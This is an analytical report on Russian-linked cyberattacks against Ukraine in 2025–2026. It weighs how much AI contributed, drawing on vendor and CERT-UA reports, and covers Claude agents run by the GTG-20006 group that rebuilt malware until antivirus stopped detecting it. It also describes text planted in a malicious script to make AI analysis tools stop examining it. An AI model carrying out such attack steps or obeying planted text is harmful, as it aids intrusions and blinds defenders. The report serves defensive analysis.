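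GREYVIBE, a Russian-speaking group that has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025, comes closer to LAMEHUG. In *GREYVIBE*, a study for WithSecure (the company that Ilves advises), Hassan Nejad found strong signs that the group used AI to write commands and scripts for computers it had already broken into. The operators had the commands written elsewhere and sent them through two remote-control programs, PhantomRelay and LegionRelay, rather than having the malware request them from a model. This gives the attackers commands suited to a particular victim, which they can read and correct before sending. The victim's computer never contacts an AI service, and the malware carries no access key that someone might cancel. But a person has to take part, which limits how many computers the group can handle at once.

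For most spying, this arrangement seems better than LAMEHUG's, which may be one reason LAMEHUG's technique has not spread among Russian groups in Ukraine, though nobody outside those groups can know. Attackers with more ambitious plans have also had other ways to use AI. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses AI in cyberattacks against Ukraine, Europe, targeting WhatsApp accounts* reports that the hackers Anthropic caught using Claude had it modify malware automatically when security products detected it.

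PROMPTSPY, a malicious phone app, takes the technique further. It repeatedly sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe at a certain point, and the app carries it out. Gemini therefore responds to what is on the screen, whereas LAMEHUG's model could not respond to what the malware found. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not link PROMPTSPY to Russia or report its use in Ukraine. PROMPTSPY shows that malware can let a model choose the next step on a single device, but moving through a network would also require finding other machines and getting into them.

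### What defenders look for

After Google's report of November 2025, the security company Field Effect advised organisations to monitor their connections to AI services, restrict access to the keys for those services and keep the protection on their computers up to date. Monitoring works best where few people use such services. A ministry can allow AI services only on the computers that need them and treat a connection from any other computer as a warning sign. Software companies will find this harder, because their own programs may connect to Hugging Face regularly.

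Protecting Hugging Face keys mainly helps people other than the keys' owners. A company that leaves its key in public code may end up paying for requests from malware in Ukraine. If it monitors its account for unexpected use, it may notice the malware before the victims do.

Defenders can also search suspicious files for what this kind of malware has to carry, such as the address of an AI service, a key and requests in ordinary language. Obfuscation makes this harder. Because Qwen is freely available, analysts who recover the requests can send them to the same model and see what sort of commands it returns, even after Hugging Face has cancelled the key.

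As with WRECKSTEEL, the most dependable signs are the malware's actions. A program that has just arrived in an email attachment has no good reason to list the computer's hardware and copy a large number of documents. TrendAI Research recommends watching what a program does on the computer as well as where it connects, because many attackers now hide their traffic in services that organisations trust. That advice is not specific to AI and would also help against PRISMEX.

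Attackers have also begun to interfere with defenders' AI. In August 2026 the security company ESET found that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put text into a malicious script to make AI analysis tools stop examining it, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026). Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, said that such tools need other layers of protection, such as running suspicious files in isolation and watching how they behave. He added that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with a complex AI model.

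## The espionage campaign run with Claude

LAMEHUG's model wrote commands but never received their output. Another group of Russian hackers used a model much more extensively, connecting Anthropic's Claude to tools and having it run commands on victims' systems, collect passwords and move through networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard. The main source on the campaign is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September.

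Anthropic's hacking cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic gives no separate dates for this group, so the hackers may have started using Claude later than December. In a 31 July report on what appear to be the same hackers, Microsoft (2026) dates the start of their AI-assisted operations to February. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. According to Anthropic, none of the hacking cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

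### Finding the targets

Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live attacks. They were mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group also scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. This figure looks larger than the first, so Anthropic presumably does not count every scanned organisation as a target.

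Scanning means checking from outside which systems an organisation has on the internet and what software they run. Anthropic does not report that the hackers broke into any of the Ukrainian agencies they scanned.

Claude identified the email and remote-access systems and searched public sources to build lists of phishing targets. In the water company example, this corresponds to finding the accountant. People decided which organisations to attack.

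### Phishing through a genuine sign-in page

The group gained access mainly through device code phishing. Microsoft lets people sign in on devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions, by entering a short code on a phone or computer. An attacker can start such a sign-in on his own machine and persuade someone else to enter the code. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real page, thinking she is confirming her own login, and gives the attacker access to her account. Checking the web address does not protect her, because the address is correct.

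AI found and registered suitable web addresses for this trick, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for it. The hackers stepped in mainly to edit "skills", saved instructions that tell Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, how to carry out a task.

A successful sign-in gives the attacker tokens, digital passes that keep an account open without the password. The group used AI to register its own devices with victims' organisations, which made it harder to shut out. Scheduled jobs automatically renewed the tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Anthropic does not name their countries.

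The technique did not depend on AI. Microsoft had seen Midnight Blizzard use it since August 2024 and found nothing fundamentally new in it. Anthropic says campaigns like this used to require a team of operators. A state intelligence service already has such teams, so AI probably helps it mainly by letting the same people pursue more targets at once.

### Hotel Wi-Fi

The group also attacked travellers through their hotels. Anthropic found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi. The hackers used administrators' login details to change the records that tell a guest's device where to find a website, so the device connected to the hackers' servers instead. The guest then saw a fake warning or update notice with a prompt to install software. The group had malware ready for Windows, Android and iPhones, including a set of iPhone exploits called DarkSword.

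Microsoft calls these attacks CaptiveCrunch, presumably after the captive portal, the page a hotel guest must complete before going online. It had watched them since early May 2026 and found compromised networks in several countries. Because many used similar equipment and management systems, Microsoft suspected that the attackers had got into services shared by many venues. The three Wi-Fi companies in Anthropic's account fit that suspicion.

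ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cyber response team, reports attacks of this kind in several American cities and parts of India and Saudi Arabia. The method works on Ukrainians when they travel abroad and use networks that no Ukrainian agency monitors. According to Anthropic, the hackers could combine guest records from hotel systems with data from guests' devices to choose targets. They were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

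On Windows computers the group installed a program that Microsoft calls CornFlake. It records keystrokes, copies files and can turn on the microphone and camera. The hackers controlled it from a web page that listed the infected computers and let them browse files, take screenshots or type commands. Microsoft calls each copy of CornFlake an "agent", in the older sense of a program that runs commands from a server, not an AI agent. In Microsoft's description, a person sends the commands.

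AI's role in the hotel attacks is harder to establish than its role in the phishing. Microsoft says AI supported a "significant portion" of the operations but does not say which parts. Its most specific evidence is ChocoShell, a script that steals browser passwords and login tokens, which Microsoft thinks AI may have helped to write. The script's comments give the reasons for each decision and explain how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Anthropic has better evidence because it has records of the hackers' requests. It says they used AI at every point in their operations, but it does not specify whether Claude or a person changed the hotels' records.

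### WhatsApp accounts

WhatsApp lets users link other devices, such as an office computer, to the account on their phone. The hackers linked victims' accounts to browsers that ran without a visible window. They turned off read receipts so that the victims would not notice, and exported large numbers of conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. They targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way.

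They used a freely available program for automating WhatsApp for some of this. Anthropic does not explain how they linked the accounts, or how much Claude did afterwards. A program with fixed instructions could export the conversations without a language model, so Claude may have contributed more to setting up the system than to running it.

These takeovers also threaten the informal network that Ilves and Rogers praise, since its members rely partly on WhatsApp. Someone who takes over one account can read what many other people have written to it. Personal accounts have no administrator to notice an unfamiliar device.

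### Drone technology and other stolen data

Apart from Ukrainian officials, the group was most interested in drones. It exported the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and targeted a maker of military drones. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which is the set of code and tools that engineers need to build the system into their own products.

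The hackers then spent several days working out the system's design. They recovered its architecture, parts list and suppliers, along with details of a product the company had not yet announced. They used Claude for this work, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic's own account is less explicit, though the company presumably knows about the work because the hackers did it with Claude. The supplier list may be as useful to Russia as the design, because it shows which companies to attack next.

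Anthropic's most detailed example of an intrusion into a whole network comes from North Africa. The group stole passwords for a government technology authority's VPN, which staff use to connect remotely, and used them to take over the server that manages all user accounts. It then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. In a separate operation, it found flaws in camera streaming services that let it watch victims' live video.

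The group stole hundreds of gigabytes in total, and AI extracted and organised the material. This may have been more useful to the hackers than the help with breaking in. A mailbox can hold years of messages about meetings and invoices, and only a few about a new drone. A model can sort through them far faster than a person, and in several languages. The hackers still reviewed the results. Anthropic does not assess how well Claude sorted the material, and if it missed an important message, the hackers would not have known.

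### The malware-rebuilding loop

When an antivirus company finds new malware, it can send its customers a signature that detects it. The attackers then have to find out what triggered the detection, change the program and test it again. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents, which checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, agents changed and rebuilt the program, and they were to continue until the product no longer detected it. The new version then went to a disposable server, from which victims' computers could download it.

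Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. It says that new detection signatures used to slow attackers down, but that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can develop and distribute them.

Suppose an antivirus company finds the program on the water company accountant's computer on a Monday morning. It writes a signature, checks that it does not block harmless software, and sends it out that afternoon. If the attackers' agents have produced a new version by then, the signature will detect old copies on other computers but will not stop the next attack. The antivirus company has to start again, and the attackers have spent very little.

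Microsoft's observations support part of the argument, because it saw the group change CornFlake rapidly, though it did not attribute the changes to AI agents. Anthropic describes how the hackers designed the loop and says they used Claude to modify and redeploy malware after security products flagged it. It does not report how long this took or how often the new version escaped detection on a real victim's computer, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the agents were faster than the antivirus companies.

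The hackers do not seem to have relied on the loop alone, since some of their malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving new signatures. They had good reason to block them, because improving the malware on a server does not protect copies already on victims' computers from detection.

### Detection that does not depend on the file

The loop mainly defeats signatures, which recognise known files or code, and Anthropic's warning concerns defenders who rely on such "static detections alone". Many of the detections that Microsoft lists for the same hackers are triggered by behaviour, which rewriting the code does not hide, as with WRECKSTEEL. They react when a program tampers with virus scanning or reads the passwords saved in a browser, or when someone signs in to an account by device code in an unusual way.

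Attackers can adapt to behavioural detection too. ChocoShell avoids a way of downloading files that would have triggered one of Microsoft's behavioural detections. An agent could probably test for these detections just as it tests for signatures. But changing what a program does is harder than changing how its code looks, because the new method still has to work.

Other parts of the campaign put no malware on the victim's computer. When a victim enters a device code on Microsoft's page, the attackers get a valid token and can use it to export the victim's mailbox. Antivirus software does not protect against this, and the rebuilding loop gives the attackers no advantage. The victim's employer can look for unfamiliar devices and strange logins. It can also block this route into the account by switching off device code sign-in, which Microsoft recommends wherever possible.

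Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for organisations with little protection beyond antivirus software, such as the town water company. A ministry whose SOC monitors logins as well as files is at less risk from the loop, although it has to pay staff to do this.

### How much the agents did on their own

Ilves and Rogers published their article six weeks after Anthropic's report but do not mention it. The report describes the public case closest to their claim that Russian agents move through Ukrainian networks "on their own".

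Anthropic says that Claude carried out parts of the intrusions itself, including lateral movement, but "under the actor's direction". In a comparison of its cases, it places this use of Claude in the middle of the range, with "a human making each individual targeting decision". It is unclear what counts as a targeting decision. If the hackers chose an organisation and let Claude choose the machines inside it, Ilves and Rogers are nearly right, but if the hackers chose each machine, Claude was only carrying out orders quickly. Anthropic does not say that Claude moved through any network in Ukraine.

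The agents had more freedom in other parts of the campaign. Ilves and Rogers write that human operators decide whether to steal data, but GTG-20006's scheduled jobs copied files from cloud accounts without waiting for anyone to decide, although a person must have decided to set them up. The agents that rebuilt malware were also meant to work without approval for each change. But neither task required an agent to navigate an unfamiliar network. Ilves and Rogers also mention shutting services down, whereas Anthropic describes only spying by this group.

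Other hackers gave their agents more independence in the same months. The most independent agents Anthropic describes were run by several criminal groups and a French-speaking political activist, and they attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. One of the criminal groups speaks Russian, but Anthropic does not link it to the Russian state and says its targets were hotel booking platforms, financial technology companies and AI companies. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for spying earlier, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

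What Ilves and Rogers describe is therefore technically plausible. Russian spies may still prefer to supervise their AI agents more closely than criminals do, because one clumsy command could lose them access that they may hope to keep for years, whereas a thief needs it for only a few hours.

Journalists have exaggerated the agents' independence too. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) says in its subtitle that Russian operators are handing their "entire" espionage workflows to AI agents. In Anthropic's account, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

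Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases, so greater autonomy does not always mean greater harm. But autonomy affects how much time defenders have. If an agent has to wait for a person's approval before it enters the next machine, defenders have longer to notice the intrusion on the first.

### Which Russian service

Ilves and Rogers name the FSB and the General Staff but not the SVR, the service Western governments say is behind Midnight Blizzard. If they meant this campaign, they named the wrong services, but they may know of other cases from their work.

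The hotel attacks could have been mistaken for the work of the GRU's APT28. In April 2026 Microsoft had disclosed that APT28 was redirecting internet traffic by a similar method, and CPO Magazine reports that the security company ReliaQuest described a campaign similar to CaptiveCrunch and linked to APT28. Microsoft assigns CaptiveCrunch to Midnight Blizzard because the tools, the phishing and the choice of victims resemble that group's earlier operations. It believes that Midnight Blizzard and APT28 share methods but work independently.

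Anthropic more cautiously describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard. It says one of the operators is a Russian speaker who called himself JackPoterz. The public reporting includes Microsoft's, so the two companies' agreement should not count as two independent findings.

### What Anthropic could see

An agent that runs a command on a victim's computer normally receives the result, so Anthropic could see some of what happened on those computers as well as the hackers' requests. But it could not see what the hackers did by hand or with another company's model.

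The hackers may also have used other models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI found state-linked attackers often planned with ChatGPT and then used a different model to carry out the plan. OpenAI also confirmed that one group had apparently used both ChatGPT and Claude. Microsoft thanked both OpenAI and Anthropic for help with the CaptiveCrunch investigation, which may mean that the hackers used OpenAI's models too, but Microsoft does not say so.

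Anthropic also has an interest in how people see the misuse of its products. A dramatic case makes its investigators look good and supports its warnings about more capable models. Its assurance that nobody used Fable or Mythos for hacking protects the reputation of its best models. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked its most notable cases, and Martin points out that it gives no overall figures on misuse. The report does not show whether other Russian groups used Claude against Ukraine. Its account of GTG-20006 also leaves out how long the group worked before Anthropic stopped it and whether Claude refused any of its requests.

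Anthropic could have kept the case private. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, noted that the public knows about these attacks only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that companies will stop publishing such findings unless governments and others encourage or require it.

Microsoft is the best check on Anthropic's account, because the hackers attacked Microsoft's Windows and sign-in systems and it could see the effects on its customers. Microsoft confirms the hotel attacks and the device code phishing, and agrees that the group used AI, but does not report an AI agent moving through a victim's network. The two companies worked together, so some of what Microsoft knows about the use of AI may have come from Anthropic.

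### Russian and Ukrainian responses

The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). On 14 July, before Microsoft and Anthropic published their reports, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov rejected European accusations of cyberattacks and said that Europe never provides evidence, according to *В Кремле отреагировали на обвинения Европы* (2026) by the Russian state media outlet Vesti.ru. Both companies published technical traces that other specialists can check. These can link one attack to another, but they cannot show on their own who employs the attackers.

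No Ukrainian agency seems to have commented publicly on the case. The Kyiv Independent relied on Anthropic's report and quoted no Ukrainian officials. Ferchuk spoke about AI in general terms in October. Her ministry also urged government agencies to finish forming their cybersecurity teams within weeks, according to Censor.NET's *Russia has stepped up cyberattacks on Ukrainian government institutions and businesses*.

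The agencies may know more than they have said, since Anthropic reports that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". They would also have good reason not to reveal which of the scanned systems had weaknesses, at least until they had fixed them.

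## Attacks on phones, state registers and utilities in 2026

Ilves and Rogers state that AI is behind a surge in low-severity attacks, then list the targets of Russian attacks, which include law enforcement agencies, private notaries and medical institutions. They write that some attacks "jam military mobile devices", others "generate fake air raid alerts", and others steal a phone's location, photos, contacts and call logs. Because the list comes straight after the statement about AI, readers will probably assume that AI is involved in all of these attacks.

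Several of these items resemble attacks in CERT-UA's report on the first half of 2026, which SSSCIP published at the end of September. In the report, CERT-UA describes attackers using AI to write code, generate web pages and adapt phishing. But in RBC-Ukraine's summary, CERT-UA is describing attackers in general and does not connect this use of AI with the attacks on phones, notaries or utilities.

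### Fake apps on Android phones

Android phones can install apps from any web page once the owner agrees, whereas iPhones normally accept them only from Apple's store. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two fairly new hacking clusters took advantage of this. One of them, UAC-0244, built websites that imitated the Ukrainian army's 3rd Army Corps and invited visitors to "take a test". It also ran a site for a supposed men's club. People who installed apps from these sites got CamelSpy, which collects the phone's location, SIM card details, contacts, call logs and stored pictures.

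The other cluster, UAC-0263, offered apps for air-raid alerts and fuel discounts. These contained BTMOB, malware that lets the attackers control the phone remotely and steal data from it. An alert app is a good disguise because a genuine one has reason to ask for the owner's location and run all day.

A soldier's phone location may show where his unit sleeps, and his call log may show who commands it. Militarnyi's *Hackers Create Fake Ukrainian Army Brigade Websites and Air-Raid Alert Apps* (2026) cites the Security Service of Ukraine as saying that Russian intelligence also imitates official websites and social media pages to recruit people and learn what Ukrainian forces are doing. LB.ua (2026) reports that the service has blocked more than 50 sites and pages that copied its branding.

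CamelSpy steals almost exactly what Ilves and Rogers say attackers take from phones, so they were probably referring to this malware. Antoniuk's description of it does not mention AI. The fake army and fuel discount sites are the kind of web page that CERT-UA says attackers now generate with AI, so some suspicion is reasonable, but neither Antoniuk nor Militarnyi reports whether AI was used to make them.

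Their statement about jamming is harder to match with any reported attack. Jamming normally means drowning out a radio signal, which armies do with transmitters rather than malware. The attacks on soldiers' phones in these accounts work only if the phone stays connected, because it has to send out the stolen data. Ilves and Rogers may have meant "hack", or may know of another kind of attack from their work.

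### DarkSword and hacked websites

Getting spyware onto an iPhone usually takes more skill. Hackers broke into genuine Ukrainian news and government websites and used them to attack visitors' iPhones with DarkSword, an exploit kit, which is a set of ready-made attacks on software flaws. Specialists call this a watering-hole attack, because the attackers wait where their victims already go. DarkSword exploits flaws in Apple's Safari browser and the iPhone's operating system, and may work without the owner tapping anything.

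The security company Lookout found that a group it calls UNC6353 had used DarkSword against Ukrainians since at least late 2025, according to Antoniuk. The hacked sites included those of a local court and a regional news outlet that covers the war. Google's researchers found that the campaign continued until at least March 2026, and CERT-UA helped counter it, according to GeekWeek's *Smartfony nowym celem hakerów. Podszywają się pod ukraińską armię* (2026).

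DarkSword can copy a phone's passwords, messages, contacts and call histories within minutes and then remove its traces. By contrast, UNN's *Hackers are changing tactics and moving to long-term system access* reports that CERT-UA saw hackers who break into computer networks turn from quick thefts to long-term access in the second half of 2025. A single theft from a phone may be enough because the phone already holds years of messages. Lookout identified one possible infection, at a food processing company, but there may have been many more because DarkSword leaves investigators little to find.

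Being careful protects users less here than against the fake Android apps, because the website is real and they have visited it before. Their best defence is to install Apple's updates. Researchers at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, cited by GeekWeek, say that opening a page is enough to infect a phone, but only if the phone still has the flaws.

CERT-UA's findings on DarkSword, as Antoniuk and GeekWeek report them, do not involve AI. GTG-20006, which used Claude, also had DarkSword, but this does not show that AI played a part in the attacks through Ukrainian websites. Finding the flaws and turning them into a reliable tool is much of the difficult work in such an attack, and a group that obtains the finished kit can skip it, with or without a language model.

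### False air-raid alerts

The press summaries of CERT-UA's report mention fake alert apps, but not fake alerts. The attackers use the apps to steal data, and an app that gave accurate warnings would serve them better than one that gave false warnings, because people would keep it on their phones. Ilves and Rogers may have confused fake alert apps with fake alerts.

Nine days after their article appeared, hackers did send false alerts. On 1 November 2026 Ukraine's air-raid alert service announced that "unauthorized parties" had interfered with its app, according to Mint's *Ukraine, Russia emergency alert apps hit by cyberattacks*, which relies on the Associated Press. The messages warned of dangerous radiation, a chemical threat and public disturbances in Kyiv. The authorities suspended the app and restored it overnight. Yurii Ihnat, an air force spokesman, said the app is separate from the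 military's own systems.

This attack could have done more harm than the theft of a contact list, because a false alarm may send people to the wrong place and repeated ones may lead them to ignore the next real one. While the app was down, Ukrainians had to rely on sirens and official social media channels.

The Ukrainian government's strategic communications centre blamed Russia, pointing out that one message in Russian mentioned the Oreshnik, a Russian ballistic missile, according to Cotidianul's *Atac cibernetic asupra aplicațiilor de urgență din Ucraina și Rusia*. This is weak evidence, since anyone could have mentioned the missile. A Russian Telegram channel linked to the security services said that a group called Hitcore had claimed responsibility, but the Associated Press could not verify this.

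Neither account mentions AI in the attack on the Ukrainian app. The English messages contained spelling and grammatical errors, and other messages mixed Russian with Ukrainian. A language model would have avoided most of these errors, so a person probably wrote them. AI could still have helped the hackers get in, but neither account explains how they did it. Russia's emergencies ministry reported a similar attack on its own app within hours. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said more of the attacks on Russian agencies now involve AI, but in Mint's account he did not say this one did.

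### Notaries and state registers

The cluster UAC-0173 attacks notaries, military recruitment offices and the service centres where Ukrainians deal with official paperwork. It aims to put false data into state registers, according to RBC-Ukraine. CERT-UA warned again in October that the group tries to gain hidden access to the computers of people who work with the registers, Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Хакери атакують фахівців із доступом до державних реєстрів* (2026).

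Ukraine's Notary Chamber warned notaries about emails of this kind in May, without naming the group behind them. The emails imitate messages from the justice authorities and contain a picture that looks like an attached archive, with a title such as "Documents" or "Seminar". Clicking the picture downloads malware that may give the attackers access to the notary's computer and any register she has open, according to Sud.ua's report on the warning.

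Notaries are useful targets because they can make entries in state registers. When a flat changes owners, a Ukrainian notary can enter the new owner in the property register from her office. An attacker who controls her computer while she is logged in may be able to make an entry that looks like hers without breaking into the register itself. The register's security staff would see an authorised user doing her normal job.

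A false entry in a state register can be worse than a missing one. The December 2024 attack put 14 registers out of action, and border guards could not check who was allowed to leave the country, according to Regard sur l'Est's *Ukraine*. The outage was obvious, and the state could rebuild the registers from copies. But a false record of a flat's sale, among millions of real ones, may go unnoticed until the rightful owner tries to sell. By then someone may have bought the flat in good faith or borrowed against it, and a court may have to decide who owns it.

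The Notary Chamber lists registers of property, companies, births and marriages, and land among those at risk. A false entry at a recruitment office would most obviously be used to show that a man is exempt from service, although RBC-Ukraine does not say which records the group wanted to change. Such entries are worth money, and in February 2025 CERT-UA described UAC-0173 as an organised criminal group that worked for payment. Ilves and Rogers begin their article with hackers associated with the FSB and the General Staff, but the 2026 warnings, as reported, do not connect UAC-0173 with either.

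None of these reports links the attacks on notaries to AI. A language model could easily write a convincing notice from a justice department, and CERT-UA's general remark about AI adapting phishing to different themes may cover such emails. The Notary Chamber advises notaries to check the sender's full address, see where a link leads before clicking, and remember that the email program shows real attachments outside the text of the message. These checks depend little on how well an email is written, so a well-written phishing email would fail them too.

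### Hospitals and clinics

The evidence of AI use is somewhat better for the attacks on medical institutions in spring 2026. A Cyber Express headline reported a "surge" in attacks on hospitals, referring to UAC-0247, a cluster that sent clinics and emergency hospitals offers of humanitarian aid. Some of its links led to websites for invented organisations, and it may have generated these sites with AI. The published accounts do not suggest that it used AI to steal the data or choose the hospitals.

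In March, medical centres also received the emails that imitated CERT-UA. CERT-UA thought the group behind them, UAC-0255, had probably used AI to make its fake website. The site offered a program called AGEWHEEZE, which let the attackers watch a victim's screen live, read the clipboard, manage files and control the mouse and keyboard, according to 24 Канал's *Хакери підробили важливий урядовий сайт України й поширюють через нього вірус* (2026). On a clinic's computer, this would have exposed every patient record the staff opened. But the few infections that CERT-UA confirmed were in education.

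Neither campaign seems to have stopped a hospital from treating patients. The attackers were after information, and wartime hospitals hold plenty that would interest an intelligence service, such as the names and units of wounded soldiers. Criminals could also sell or exploit such records, so the choice of target does little to identify the attackers.

### Energy, water and gas

Sandworm, listed as UAC-0165 in CERT-UA's report, tried to break into energy, water and gas facilities through local network equipment, according to RBC-Ukraine. These are potentially the most dangerous attacks in the report, and Ilves and Rogers leave utilities out of their list of current targets.

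This equipment includes the routers and firewalls that connect a site to the outside world. In the water company example, the attackers reached the pumps through the accountant's email. A router at the pumping station could be a more direct way in. It is always on, it often cannot run antivirus software, and a small company may not update it for years. If the owner never changed the original password, the attackers do not need a software flaw to get in. Once they control the router, they may be able to reach the computers behind it without deceiving anyone.

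RBC-Ukraine does not report that any of these attempts cut off a service, but they may still have helped Sandworm prepare for later attacks. SSSCIP found that in the first half of 2025 Russia used some cyberattacks to increase the effect of physical strikes, and that GRU hackers carried out certain operations during large missile and drone attacks. Attackers need access beforehand to time an operation this way. The Estonian Information System Authority similarly cautions against reading too much into the relative calm of 2025, because serious attacks usually take long and well-hidden preparation.

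UAC-0145, a subgroup of Sandworm, had earlier relied on fake installation programs. In the summer, it showed visitors to hacked websites a fake test to prove they were human, which tricked them into installing malware. It also sent other malware through messaging apps. It targeted both Windows computers and Android phones, according to ThaiCERT's *UAC-0145 Hackers Use ClickFix Technique and Fake Applications to Target Users* (2026).

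RBC-Ukraine and ThaiCERT do not link AI to either operation. A language model could help hackers understand an unfamiliar router or control system by explaining its manual in seconds. But Sandworm blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016, so it had specialists in industrial systems long before such help was available.

### New flaws within days

Microsoft announced a dangerous flaw in Office on 26 January 2026. The next day, attackers created a document about EU consultations on Ukraine that exploited the flaw, and began sending malicious emails. The emails appeared to come from the national weather service and went to more than 60 addresses at Ukrainian ministries and other government agencies, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Низка держорганів зазнали кібератак, які користуються вразливістю Microsoft Office* (2026). Opening the attachment gave the hackers access to the computer. CERT-UA attributed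 the attacks to APT28 and found three more such documents, aimed at organisations in the EU. For one of those attacks, on 30 January, the hackers used a web address registered the same day.

APT28 is similarly quick to exploit new flaws in email programs, according to RBC-Ukraine, and these attacks may only require the victim to open the message.

APT28 may have had more than one day to prepare, so it could have moved this fast without AI, even though one day alone seems too short. TrendAI Research says the group began an Office attack before the flaw was public. That attack may belong to the same operation, since both hid code in an image file and used a legitimate cloud storage service. If so, APT28 already had a working attack when Microsoft made its announcement, and needed only a new document and a list of addresses. It would then have had good reason to hurry, because Microsoft's fix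 blocked the attack on every computer that installed it.

A skilled team can develop an attack quickly even without advance knowledge of the flaw. When a company fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the mistake. Hackers did this long before language models existed. A model can probably speed up the comparison and write a first version of the attack, but neither CERT-UA nor TrendAI reports that APT28 used one for this.

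APT28 also benefits when its victims are slow to update their software. CERT-UA expected attacks on the Office flaw to increase because users would take time to install the fix or be unable to. The flaw stays useful to APT28 on unpatched computers long after Microsoft's announcement, whether or not AI helped the group exploit it.

APT28 also has methods that do not require a new flaw in Office or email software. In spring 2026 the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, described how the group had used hijacked network devices to redirect people's connections and collect their passwords and login tokens. APT28 had taken over a wide range of these devices in the United States, the Czech Republic and elsewhere, according to NÚKIB's *Ctvrtletni prehled hrozeb pohledem NUKIB Q2 2026* (2026).

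### Attacks that work without AI

Many of the attacks that CERT-UA warns about use old methods with new pretexts. In spring 2026, attackers emailed state institutions from hacked accounts of Ukrainian companies and organisations. They attached what looked like a course completion notice from Prometheus, a popular online learning platform. A link in it led to a script that could give the attackers control of the computer, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *CERT-UA зафіксувала нові кібератаки на державні організації під виглядом сертифікатів* (2026). On 29 October the cluster UAC-0050 sent state institutions demands for unpaid electricity bills, supposedly from an accountant at the energy company DTEK. The link installed a legitimate remote administration program, Interfax-Ukraine reported. To hide which servers they controlled, the attackers listed them in the program's settings among many unrelated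 addresses.

An AI model could have written either email, as could anyone who had seen a course certificate or an electricity bill. The other common methods need even less help from AI. Attackers keep their malware on GitHub and ordinary file-sharing services and send stolen data through Telegram, so their traffic looks like that of normal users, according to LB.ua. CERT-UA concluded in its report on the first half of 2026 that attackers are relying more on deception and trust and less on technical complexity. The cyberpolice and the Security Service of Ukraine hold a similar view of 2025 and 2026, according to Frontliner's *Digital security during war*.

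The growing number of attacks may also have a simpler explanation than AI, which is the recruitment of more attackers that Potii described to the Estonian Information System Authority. More people can send more emails without AI. Many of them probably do use it, since language models are cheap and easy to use, but investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

For this reason nobody can measure AI's share of the campaign. Most of it would probably continue, though, if Russian hackers lost access to every language model. They would have to write their own phishing emails and build their own fake websites, and GTG-20006 would need more staff, but they could still hack websites, hijack routers and deceive notaries. Defenders can also block many of these attacks without knowing whether AI was involved. For example, CERT-UA's most important advice against the fake course certificates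 was to stop ordinary users' accounts from running the Windows component that the malicious script depends on.

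## The 2,500% figure and what Ukraine's incident counts show

Ilves and Rogers give only one number for the effect of AI on the volume of attacks, a 2,500% rise in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026 "compared to the previous year". They cite CERT-UA's report on those six months. There probably was a steep rise, but it seems to have started from only nine incidents, and nobody has shown that AI caused it.

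### Where the figure comes from

CERT-UA gives each incident one of four grades of severity, and SSSCIP publishes the totals twice a year.

| Half-year | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 1 | 10 | 2,454 | 110 | 2,575 |
| First half of 2025 | 1 | 6 | 2,944 | 67 | 3,018 |
| Second half of 2025 | 0 | 5 | 2,895 | 9 | 2,909 |
| First half of 2026 | – | – | – | about 234 (inferred) | 3,309 |

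The first two rows come from SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations* and the third from SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats*. The 2026 total comes from Компьютерное Обозрение's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026). Neither that article nor RBC-Ukraine's summary of the full report breaks the total down by severity, so the number of low-severity incidents in 2026 is inferred from Ilves and Rogers's percentage.

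A rise of 2,500% means 26 times as many. If the starting point was the 9 low-severity incidents of late 2025, there were 234 in early 2026. If it was the 67 of a year earlier, there were 1,742.

The smaller number, 234, is much more likely. With 1,742 low-severity incidents, only 1,567 would be left for the other three grades, so medium-severity incidents would have fallen by almost half in six months. With 234, the other grades together would have grown by about 6%, which is unremarkable. The layout of the earlier reports also supports 234. Both have a column for each grade's change from the previous half-year. The column in *Cyber Threats* lists an 87% fall in low-severity incidents, from 67 to 9. Ilves and Rogers probably took their figure from the same column in the 2026 report.

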